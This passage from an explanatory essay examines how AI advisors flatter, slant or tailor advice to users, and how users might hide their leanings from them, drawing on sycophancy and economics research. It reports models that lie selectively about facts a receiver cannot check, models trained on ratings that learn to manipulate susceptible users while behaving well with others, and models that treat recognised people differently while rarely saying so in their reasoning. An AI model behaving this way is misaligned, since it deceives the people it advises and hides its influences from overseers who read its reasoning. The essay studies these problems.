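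The user's own view had a statistically significant extra effect on every model, but the effect was small on the two commercial models. About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift came from including anyone's opinion in the prompt, whether or not it was the user's. Without the third version, that part of the shift would have been mistaken for sycophancy. Even the rest could be partly reasonable, since a user who asks about a situation may know more about it than a stranger.

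Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the models' estimates were consistent. They asked each model for its initial estimate and for how likely the evidence would be if the answer were true or false. They then used Bayes's rule to calculate what the final estimate should be and compared this with the one the model gave. When a model was already overreacting to the evidence, adding the user's view mostly increased its error. When it was underreacting, the user's view moved its estimate closer to the correct figure, but only by coincidence. These effects partly cancel out, so a model's average error can stay the same while individual answers get noticeably worse.

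### Notes from earlier conversations

A user can avoid this kind of influence by leaving her opinion out of the question. If the assistant has a memory, though, a note from an earlier conversation may put it back in. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote short conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morals. They then asked a related question whose answer was clear. Some models saw the whole earlier conversation, while others saw only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had taken from it. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly with no context switched to the user's wrong answer. For GPT-5.2, the results were as follows:

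| What the model saw before the question | Switched on science and medicine | Switched on moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's switching rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. The notes averaged only 47 tokens (a few dozen words) on the moral questions. They recorded what the user believed and left out most of what the assistant said. Models using Mem0 still switched on 42.1% of moral questions when the assistant had criticised the user's view in the original conversation, compared with 43.7% when it had supported her. The rate fell to 6.9% only when the user had admitted her mistake, because the notes then included the admission.

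The gap between the two subjects may have an innocent explanation, since a note that a user holds a certain moral principle looks like an instruction to apply it, whereas a note that she misunderstands a drug doesn't. Correct beliefs in memory also helped, leading models to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time on moral questions they had first got wrong. The models seem to have relied heavily on the notes whether they were true or false, which suits an advisor whose user is well informed. Bensal and colleagues reduced the problem by storing the assistant's side of the conversation too, or by summarising the whole exchange.

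In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a far higher failure rate. They gave 18 models neutral questions together with about ten stored facts about the user, some of which revealed her beliefs or identity. For the median model, 97% of test cases produced an answer that a judging model rated as inappropriately slanted towards her. But the researchers had used a search program to find combinations of facts and questions that made other models fail, and kept the most effective ones. The figure therefore shows that nearly every model has this weakness, but not how often users run into it.

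Less is known about very long conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer conversation histories made models more agreeable. Bensal and colleagues used conversations with at most four turns on each side, so the low rates in the first row of the table may not hold for a user who has been talking to the same assistant for months.

### Lying where nobody can check

An advisor may know which of its claims a decision-maker can verify, even if it knows nothing else about her. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) built a game around this situation in *Verification Required*. One AI model describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to another. In the smaller version, the sender knows 12 facts, and both sides know that the receiver can check six of them. The receiver may make two to four checks before it estimates all 12. The sender gains if the receiver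 overestimates certain facts, loses a little for each claim it makes, and is penalized if a check exposes a lie.

Mahmud and colleagues measured each sender's misstatements by how far its claims were from the truth, weighting each fact by how much it mattered to the sender.

| Sender | Misstatement of facts the receiver could check | Misstatement of facts it couldn't check | Facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
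| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Three of the five models misstated the uncheckable facts more than the checkable ones. Gemini 3 Flash misstated the checkable facts slightly more, and GPT-4.1 mini left out about half of the facts by weight but misstated none. With 24 facts, Gemini 3 Flash also misstated the uncheckable ones more (0.21 versus 0.07). These scores combine the size and importance of the misstatements, so they don't measure how often each model lied.

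In a further test with Grok as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, the researchers changed what the receiver could verify. When the receiver could check nothing and claims carried no penalty, Grok misstated both kinds of fact much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about anything Grok mentioned, Grok nearly stopped lying and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with this automatic checking and least accurate when it could check nothing.

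The models had an explicit incentive to mislead, and the rules penalized lies only where a check could expose them. The results show that several models can work out which lies would go unpunished and will tell them when the game rewards it, but not that an assistant without such instructions would do the same. If one did, and an official could verify its figures but not its forecasts, any slant would probably be in the forecasts.

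### Training on users' approval

An advisor may also learn to tailor its answers without instruction. In 2024, Williams and co-authors trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate users to get those ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who looked at average behaviour, or tested the model with ordinary users, could easily have missed the manipulation.

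A milder version of the problem reached the public in 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. After withdrawing it, OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this reward had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. It had also seen stored memories worsen the agreeableness in some cases, but had no evidence that they did so generally. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out susceptible users, so the episode confirms only part of what Williams and co-authors found.

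Training can also reduce sycophancy, but the model may then defer more to other people's views. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on its own estimates that best fitted Bayes's rule. The extra effect of a view being the user's, rather than another person's, fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of another person's view rose from about zero to 0.66. Mentioning the user's opinion therefore still moved the model by 0.78 in total.

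### Recognising who is asking

A model given a user's name may already have a lot of information about her. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *User awareness in frontier models* using Claude Code, a programming assistant that includes the user's email address in the model's input. They invented sessions for 280 people: 70 well-known figures in AI, 70 fictional employees of the same organisations, 70 other celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. When asked what it knew about the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people.

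The researchers then set tasks in which the user's identity should have made no difference, such as grading another answer or estimating the chance of solving a hard problem. With the well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.5 percentage points less confident that it could solve the problems, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. These average differences are tiny, but some individuals produced much larger ones. On possibly harmful requests, Claude reasoned before answering 19% of the time for ordinary users and 51% of the time for Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

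In the main experiment, Claude's recorded reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials. The researchers also compared 24 models from six families, using the name of one researcher at Anthropic. Nearly all became less confident and graded more harshly, and the newest GPT and Claude models almost never mentioned recognising her. Anyone who monitored a model by reading its reasoning would therefore miss most of these changes.

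Zhong and colleagues don't consider the changes they found obviously harmful. A model that becomes more cautious with experts isn't flattering them, and none of the tasks involved advice on a decision the user had to make. But the study shows that a model can treat a particular executive differently without being told to, which earlier tests with made-up names could not have revealed.

### Records of deployed assistants

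Records of real use show that assistants collect the kind of information that tailoring requires. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users who donated their data. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the notes without an explicit request from the user. About 52% contained psychological information, such as users' beliefs, knowledge, wishes and fears. One note recorded a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. About 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what users had told ChatGPT. The percentages are approximate because a language model did much of the sorting, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on legally defined personal data.

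Of the 1.24 million messages that Zaman and Garimella collected before filtering, 34.5% contained personal information, and the typical user revealed some within the first 14% of their message history. Users most often mentioned their jobs and education. Political views made up only 1.5% of the disclosures, which may help explain why the model had trouble inferring them.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an outsider who can't read an assistant's notes about its user can still infer much of their content from the assistant's choices. When a choice has several possible explanations, the outsider asks follow-up questions. A human advisor might use this method to learn what a client has told her assistant. Reducing the notes' influence on the assistant's choices makes this harder, but it can also make the assistant less useful to the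 client.

None of these records shows why an assistant gave particular advice. Suppose ChatGPT has noted that a depositor is worried about her bank, and later tells her the bank is sound. It might be giving its honest assessment, trying to make her feel better or serving someone who wants her to stay, and the conversation could read the same in each case. A developer could learn more by repeating the question without the note, and then with a note that she is confident. If the recommendation changes with the note, the assistant is adjusting its advice to her mood. If only the arguments change, it is tailoring its case to her, and the developer would need to know the bank's condition to tell whether the assistant is steering her or explaining well. Researchers with donated conversations usually can't run this test, because they don't have the version of the model that was used or the instructions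 it was following.

The records also contain little about officials or executives. Dash's and Zaman's teams recruited participants through crowdwork websites, and Hassabis appears in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues only as a name and an email address.

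## Concealing evidence and leanings from an AI advisor

An AI advisor gets most of its information about a user from what she writes, so she can make it harder for the advisor to tailor its advice by writing less. She might hide her leaning (the answer she currently favours) or the evidence behind it. Either can help, but how much depends on whether the advisor's objective is to please her or to steer her.

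### Yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that judge a worker by a supervisor's opinion because they have no objective measure of the worker's performance. The worker then has a reason to conform to that opinion. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because honest reports can be worth more to it than the effort it loses.

The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model using the example of a boss who has a rough estimate of some number and pays an employee to find a better one. She can reward him only for coming close to her own estimate, so if he learns what it is, he can earn the reward by repeating it. She should therefore hide her estimate until the last possible moment. The post adds that real bosses usually make their opinions clear, perhaps because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them.

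A developer that trains a model on users' ratings has a similar problem, since users rate answers partly by their own views. Suppose an advisor knows whether the bank is solvent and is rewarded whenever its answer matches the depositor's signal, which is right 70% of the time. If the advisor sees the signal, it repeats that signal, and the depositor earns the 0.165 she would have earned alone. If the advisor doesn't see the signal, its best chance of a match is to tell the truth, because the signal is usually right, and the depositor earns 0.45.

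She doesn't have to hide her signal perfectly. If the advisor guesses it correctly less than 70% of the time, the truth predicts her signal better than its guess does, so the advisor tells the truth. Above 70%, the advisor repeats its guess and she is back to 0.165. A regulator that wants her to stay is harder to guard against, since a guess that was right only 60% of the time removed everything she had gained by hiding her signal.

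Employers can deal with yes men through incentive contracts as well as secrecy. In reply to Prendergast, *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) presents a contract under which the worker both makes an effort and reports truthfully. But a chatbot's developer decides what its training rewards, so the user can only control what to tell it.

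An advisor can also pander to a decision-maker without knowing anything private about her. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the advisor wants her to choose the best project but ignores what she could gain by rejecting them all. He therefore favours projects that will look better to her, sometimes when another project would be better for both.

### Neutral questions

The easiest way to hide a leaning is to ask a question instead of stating an opinion. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements. Some were plain claims, and others began with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two of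 these models scored the responses for agreement, flattery and similar behaviour.

Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and the scores rose with the user's certainty. Dubois and colleagues then tried to reduce the scores for statements. The reductions below follow from the estimates in their statistical model.

| What happened to the user's statement | Reduction in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
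|---|---|
| A separate model turned it into a question | 81% |
| The answering model turned it into a question first | 62% |
| The answering model had an instruction not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| The answering model changed "I" to "the user" | 21% |

The method in the first row is the only one in which the answering model never receives the original statement, which may be why it works best. A user can also withhold her original statement by rewriting her message before she sends it.

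The near-zero scores for questions partly reflect the measure, because a model can hardly agree too much with someone who hasn't given an opinion. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether neutral questions lead to more accurate advice. Dubois and colleagues list that question as something to test, along with longer conversations and prompts written by real users.

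A question can also reveal a leaning. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found leading questions in about 23% of the messages in which users asked chatbots about medical treatments. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal choices between two options, such as what to name a cat. Parikh asked about both options and allowed only yes or no answers, so a model that always favoured exactly one option in each pair would say yes half the time.

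| Question | Yes, as worded | Yes, as a statement ending in "right?" | Yes, as a statement ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

None of the questions in the first column states an opinion, yet the agreement rate ranges from 31% to 71%. When asked "Should I go with Luna?", models often approved whichever name the user asked about. When shown both names, they often rejected both, though Parikh couldn't tell a rejection from a refusal to choose. A user can probably avoid much of this by asking the model to compare the options instead of asking for a yes or no.

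A decision-maker can't easily get a franker answer by changing her tone. Many newer models agreed less when the user added "right?", as if trained to resist requests for confirmation. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the plain question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. Sounding unsure didn't help either: "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it was framed for an expert.

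Rephrasing an opinion doesn't hide it from a model if the new wording still shows which answer the user prefers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that a small set of components inside a model picks up the user's opinion before the model retrieves an answer, and that the same components did this for all such phrasings.

### Sessions without memory and questions from an aide

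Asking a neutral question helps little if the assistant has notes on what the user thinks. Bensal and colleagues found that such notes could lead a model to adopt the user's mistakes. In *OP-Bench* (2026), models also used more deferential and agreeable language when they had memories of the user, whatever the user's background. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement, although not in Llama 4 Scout, and earlier conversations didn't make GPT 5.1 more sycophantic.

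A session without memory hides earlier conversations and past choices, but the order of questions can still reveal a leaning. If a depositor asks about the penalty for early withdrawal, then the limit on deposit insurance, and then whether her bank is sound, the assistant can infer what she fears. She can ask the main question first, or ask each question in a new session. Her reaction to the answer also reveals something. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that objections with no stated answer, such as "are you sure?", affect a model through a different mechanism from opinions. Her views therefore influence the first answer in a new session least.

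An official can hide her identity by having an aide consult the AI, which is useful because Zhong and colleagues found that models treat some well-known people differently. This helps much less if the aide passes on her opinion. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agree more with opinions introduced by "I believe" than by "they believe", but Dubois and colleagues found only a small difference. Atwell and colleagues also found that several models shifted towards an opinion even when it belonged to somebody else.

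An aide who knows the official's view may behave like Prendergast's worker and phrase the question to get the answer the official wants, so it is safest if the aide doesn't know that view. The aide's email address and the subject of the question can still reveal something, since a question about one bank from a finance ministry suggests that somebody at the ministry is worried about that bank.

### Recording a judgment and keeping back a fact

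Before she reads the advice, the depositor can write down what she would do. Her judgment stays hidden only if she keeps the note where the assistant can't read it. The note also lets her see how the advice changes her decisions.

Suppose her signal is right 70% of the time. An honest advisor that knows the truth would change her choice in 30% of cases, half of them from "run" to "stay" and half the other way. A regulator that sees her signal would change it in 28.5% of cases, always from "run" to "stay". After about 18 decisions with the regulator, she could expect her notes to show five changes, all towards staying. If an honest advisor changed her choice five times, all five changes would be towards staying only once in 32 times. She can't rule out an innocent explanation from the notes, such as a friend who is too pessimistic, and they don't help with a decision she makes only once.

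She can test an advisor sooner by withholding a fact. Suppose she knows the bank filed its accounts late, and she asks for the main risks without mentioning it. If an honest advisor would mention the late filing 90% of the time and a steering one 30% of the time, an answer that omits it raises her estimate of the chance that the advisor is steering her from 20% to 64%, and an answer that includes it lowers her estimate to 8%.

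The test fails if the advisor expects her to know the fact. Several models in the game by Mahmud and colleagues misstated facts more when the other side couldn't check them, so an advisor might report the accounts honestly but slant its forecast. The question can also reveal the test, for example if she asks whether the bank has had any trouble with its filings.

She can test for sycophancy by asking the same question in two sessions and claiming opposite views. *SWAY* (2026) uses this kind of counterfactual comparison to measure sycophancy in models. But an advisor that tells everyone to stay would pass, because it gives the same answer both times.

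### Asking several advisors

Competition between advisors may not help someone whose beliefs they can see. Board and Lu (2018), in *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets*, studied buyers who go from one seller to the next looking for information about the same product. Suppose the product suits one buyer in three. Those buyers would gain 1 by buying it, the others would lose 1, and each visit to another seller costs 0.05.

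If sellers can track what buyers believe, each recommends the product to everyone it suits and to half of the others. Buyers then gain nothing on average, as they would with a single seller. A buyer who hears a recommendation has no reason to go elsewhere, because the next seller would see that she is already willing to buy and tell her nothing new. More reliable advice wouldn't last either, because leaving costs the buyer something. Each seller can be slightly less informative than the rest without losing her, so they all become less informative until they behave like a monopolist.

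If a buyer's beliefs are hidden, she can leave after a recommendation, pose as a new customer and get a second, independent opinion. A seller can keep her only by making its first recommendation so reliable that a second opinion isn't worth its cost of 0.05. By Board and Lu's formula, sellers then recommend the product to only about 3% of the buyers it doesn't suit. Buyers earn about 0.3, close to the 0.33 they would get from full information.

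Buyers won't all hide voluntarily, even if it costs them very little. Board and Lu compare what one buyer earns, before paying for anonymity, when the other buyers hide and when they don't.

| | Other buyers are anonymous | Other buyers are tracked |
|---|---|---|
| She is anonymous | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| She is tracked | 0.3 | 0 |

When all other customers are anonymous, sellers already give new customers reliable advice, so a customer would rather avoid the cost of becoming anonymous herself. Board and Lu conclude that individual privacy measures can't solve the problem and that there is a case for regulating tracking.

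A seller can tailor what it tells a buyer without knowing exactly what she believes. In Board and Lu's example, it only needs to know that she has visited another seller. A buyer who learned there that the product didn't suit her can't be persuaded, so the next seller assumes that she heard good news and tells her nothing more. A user who wants a second opinion from another assistant is therefore better off not pasting in the first one's answer or mentioning that she has one.

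The opinions also have to be independent. Sellers that coordinate can go back to disclosing only as much as a monopolist would, and assistants built on the same model might give the same slanted answer without coordinating. A mix of customers also weakens competition. Boleslavsky and Krasteva (2025), in *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets*, found that when some consumers search at no cost and others don't, sellers disclose only part of what they know, even when there are many sellers.

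The depositor could instead split her question among several assistants, asking one to assess a set of accounts without the bank's name, another about local property prices and a third about deposit insurance. She would tell none of them what she was deciding, so none could work out which way to slant its answer. But unusual accounts can identify a bank, and she would have to combine the answers herself to notice that the bank's loans were concentrated in a town where prices were falling.

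### What silence costs

Concealing evidence from an honest advisor can hurt the decision-maker, because the advisor can't combine that evidence with what it already knows. Suppose the depositor's friend tells her that the bank has lent heavily to one property developer. She doesn't know whether the developer can repay. The advisor does, but it doesn't know which bank made the loan. If the two facts together settle whether the bank is solvent, telling an honest advisor about the loan could earn her 0.45. If she keeps it secret, she withdraws her money and gets 0.

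She also loses the chance to have her evidence corrected. The remark might be an old rumour that the bank has since disproved, and an advisor that never hears it can't tell her so. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the AI talked people out of false beliefs after they had explained their reasons. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could change a user's meaning, make advice evasive or remove reassurance from someone who needs it.

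She may avoid some of these drawbacks by giving the advisor her evidence without her conclusion. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, make a similar distinction in training by rewarding a model separately for resisting pressure and for following the evidence in front of it. This reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points on an outside test. Cruder methods may make a model ignore good evidence too, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to revise its answers. But if she lists only bad news about a bank, her conclusion is obvious. She can include the good news as well, but an advisor trying to steer her will still benefit from knowing her evidence.

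### Revealing part of the truth

*Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers* (Ichihashi, 2020) models a customer who gains when a seller knows what suits her but loses when the seller uses that knowledge to raise the price. She decides how much to reveal before she knows the products. The seller then recommends a product and sets its price, and she sees what the product is worth to her before deciding whether to buy.

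Suppose a seller has two products, each equally likely to be worth $100 or $160 to a buyer. The more she reveals, the more often the seller can pick the better product when the two differ in value.

| How often the seller picks the better product | Price | Her average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (she reveals nothing) | $100 | $30 | $100 |
| 75% | $100 | $37.50 | $100 |
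| 100% (she reveals everything) | $160 | $0 | $120 |

The buyer does best by revealing just enough information for the recommendation to be 75% accurate. Beyond that point, the recommended product is so likely to be worth $160 to her that the seller raises the price. She can't avoid the higher price by revealing only harmless facts, because the same information that improves the recommendation also raises the price.

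The consumer is worse off if the seller promises not to use her information for pricing. When the seller has to set its prices in advance, she has no reason to withhold information. The seller expects this and charges $160, so it earns $120 and she gains nothing. Ichihashi suggests that consumers could benefit from a rule that limits how much sellers can learn about them.

An AI advisor could slant its advice where a seller would raise the price. A saver who describes her goals helps an assistant find a suitable fund, but if she also shows how much she likes the fund, the assistant has less reason to mention its fees. The comparison is loose, since Ichihashi's customer knows the product's value before she buys, while the depositor learns only later whether her bank was solvent.

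### How people already behave

People change their behaviour to influence algorithms. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants adapted their behaviour when they believed this would get them better recommendations. Older participants did so too, although one might expect them to be more naive. In a survey afterwards, participants said they behaved strategically on the platforms they normally used, sometimes to help the algorithm and sometimes to hide information from it.

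Decision-makers may find it harder to keep concealing their evidence and leanings from an assistant they use for years. In *Dynamic Privacy Choices* (Ichihashi, 2023), a platform that can commit to its future policy collects data by gradually weakening its privacy protection. In the long run, consumers lose their privacy and get little from the platform, but still use it heavily. Someone who has already told an assistant nearly everything may see little point in withholding anything more.

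### Committing to a limited response

A decision-maker can limit her actions in advance instead of hiding what she knows. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) starts with the example of a professor who describes both of his students as great. When the hiring committee tells him it can interview only one, he admits which is stronger.

Suppose a company treasurer is considering 100 banks, half of them solvent, and has no evidence of her own. As before, she gains 0.9 from a deposit in a solvent bank and loses 1 from a deposit in an insolvent one. The regulator wants her to use as many banks as possible, but prefers solvent ones if it has to choose.

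| Most banks she will use | Solvent banks the regulator recommends | Insolvent banks it recommends | Her average payoff per bank considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.45 |

A limit helps the treasurer even if she hides nothing. If she had a 70% accurate signal about each bank and the regulator saw every signal, she would earn 0.165 per bank with no limit and 0.35 with a limit of 60. Hiding her signals would earn her 0.257 per bank.

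Su and colleagues prove that, with two states and two actions, a tighter limit never hurts the decision-maker as long as the advisor's interests are partly aligned with hers and the limit would still let her act correctly if she knew the truth. With a limit of 60, a regulator that most wanted to prop up failing banks would instead recommend about 32 solvent banks and 28 insolvent ones, and she would earn nothing. In a similar example from Su and colleagues, a limit leaves the decision-maker slightly worse off than no limit.

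A limit can also backfire when there are more than two options. In another of their examples, an advisor recommends its favourite action two thirds of the time and is honest otherwise, which gives the decision-maker a payoff of 3. If she limits that action to half the time, the advisor starts to push its second choice in cases where it used to be honest, and her payoff falls to 2.83. Similarly, if a saver limits how much she puts into shares, her broker might push bonds more.

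The treasurer also has to know roughly how many banks are solvent, and to keep to her limit when the regulator praises one more bank. A written rule or a board that must approve exceptions makes it easier to keep to the limit. A depositor with a single bank can't use a quota, so she needs secrecy more.

### When concealment helps

The table gives the depositor's average payoff with different advisors. Her signal is right 70% of the time unless the table describes it differently.

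| Advisor | Her evidence is visible | Her evidence is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wants her to stay, and has a policy she knows | 0.165 | 0.257 |
| The same, but her signal is right 82.5% of the time | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Wants her to stay, and can't commit to a policy | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Knows the truth, and wants to agree with her | 0.165 | 0.45 |
| Knows the truth, and is honest | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Is honest, and can make sense of the remark about the developer | 0.45 | 0 |

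A user who doesn't know what kind of advisor she has loses little by hiding her leaning, at least for a first answer, because asking a neutral question takes no effort and she can still share her evidence afterwards. Hiding the evidence itself is riskier. It makes more sense when she can interpret the evidence without help and has a specific reason to think the advisor is biased toward a particular outcome, for example because its owner earns a commission.

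A decision-maker can gain or lose by hiding that she has any evidence. The regulator gave the depositor better information when it knew she had a source, because it had to persuade her even if the source had given her bad news. Board and Lu's sellers gave an experienced buyer less information, because they couldn't persuade anyone who had already heard bad news. A decision-maker should therefore mention a source only if she could still be persuaded after hearing bad news from it.

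If a decision-maker wrongly believes that the regulator advising her hasn't read her private notes, she may trust its reassurances too much and end up worse off than with no advisor.
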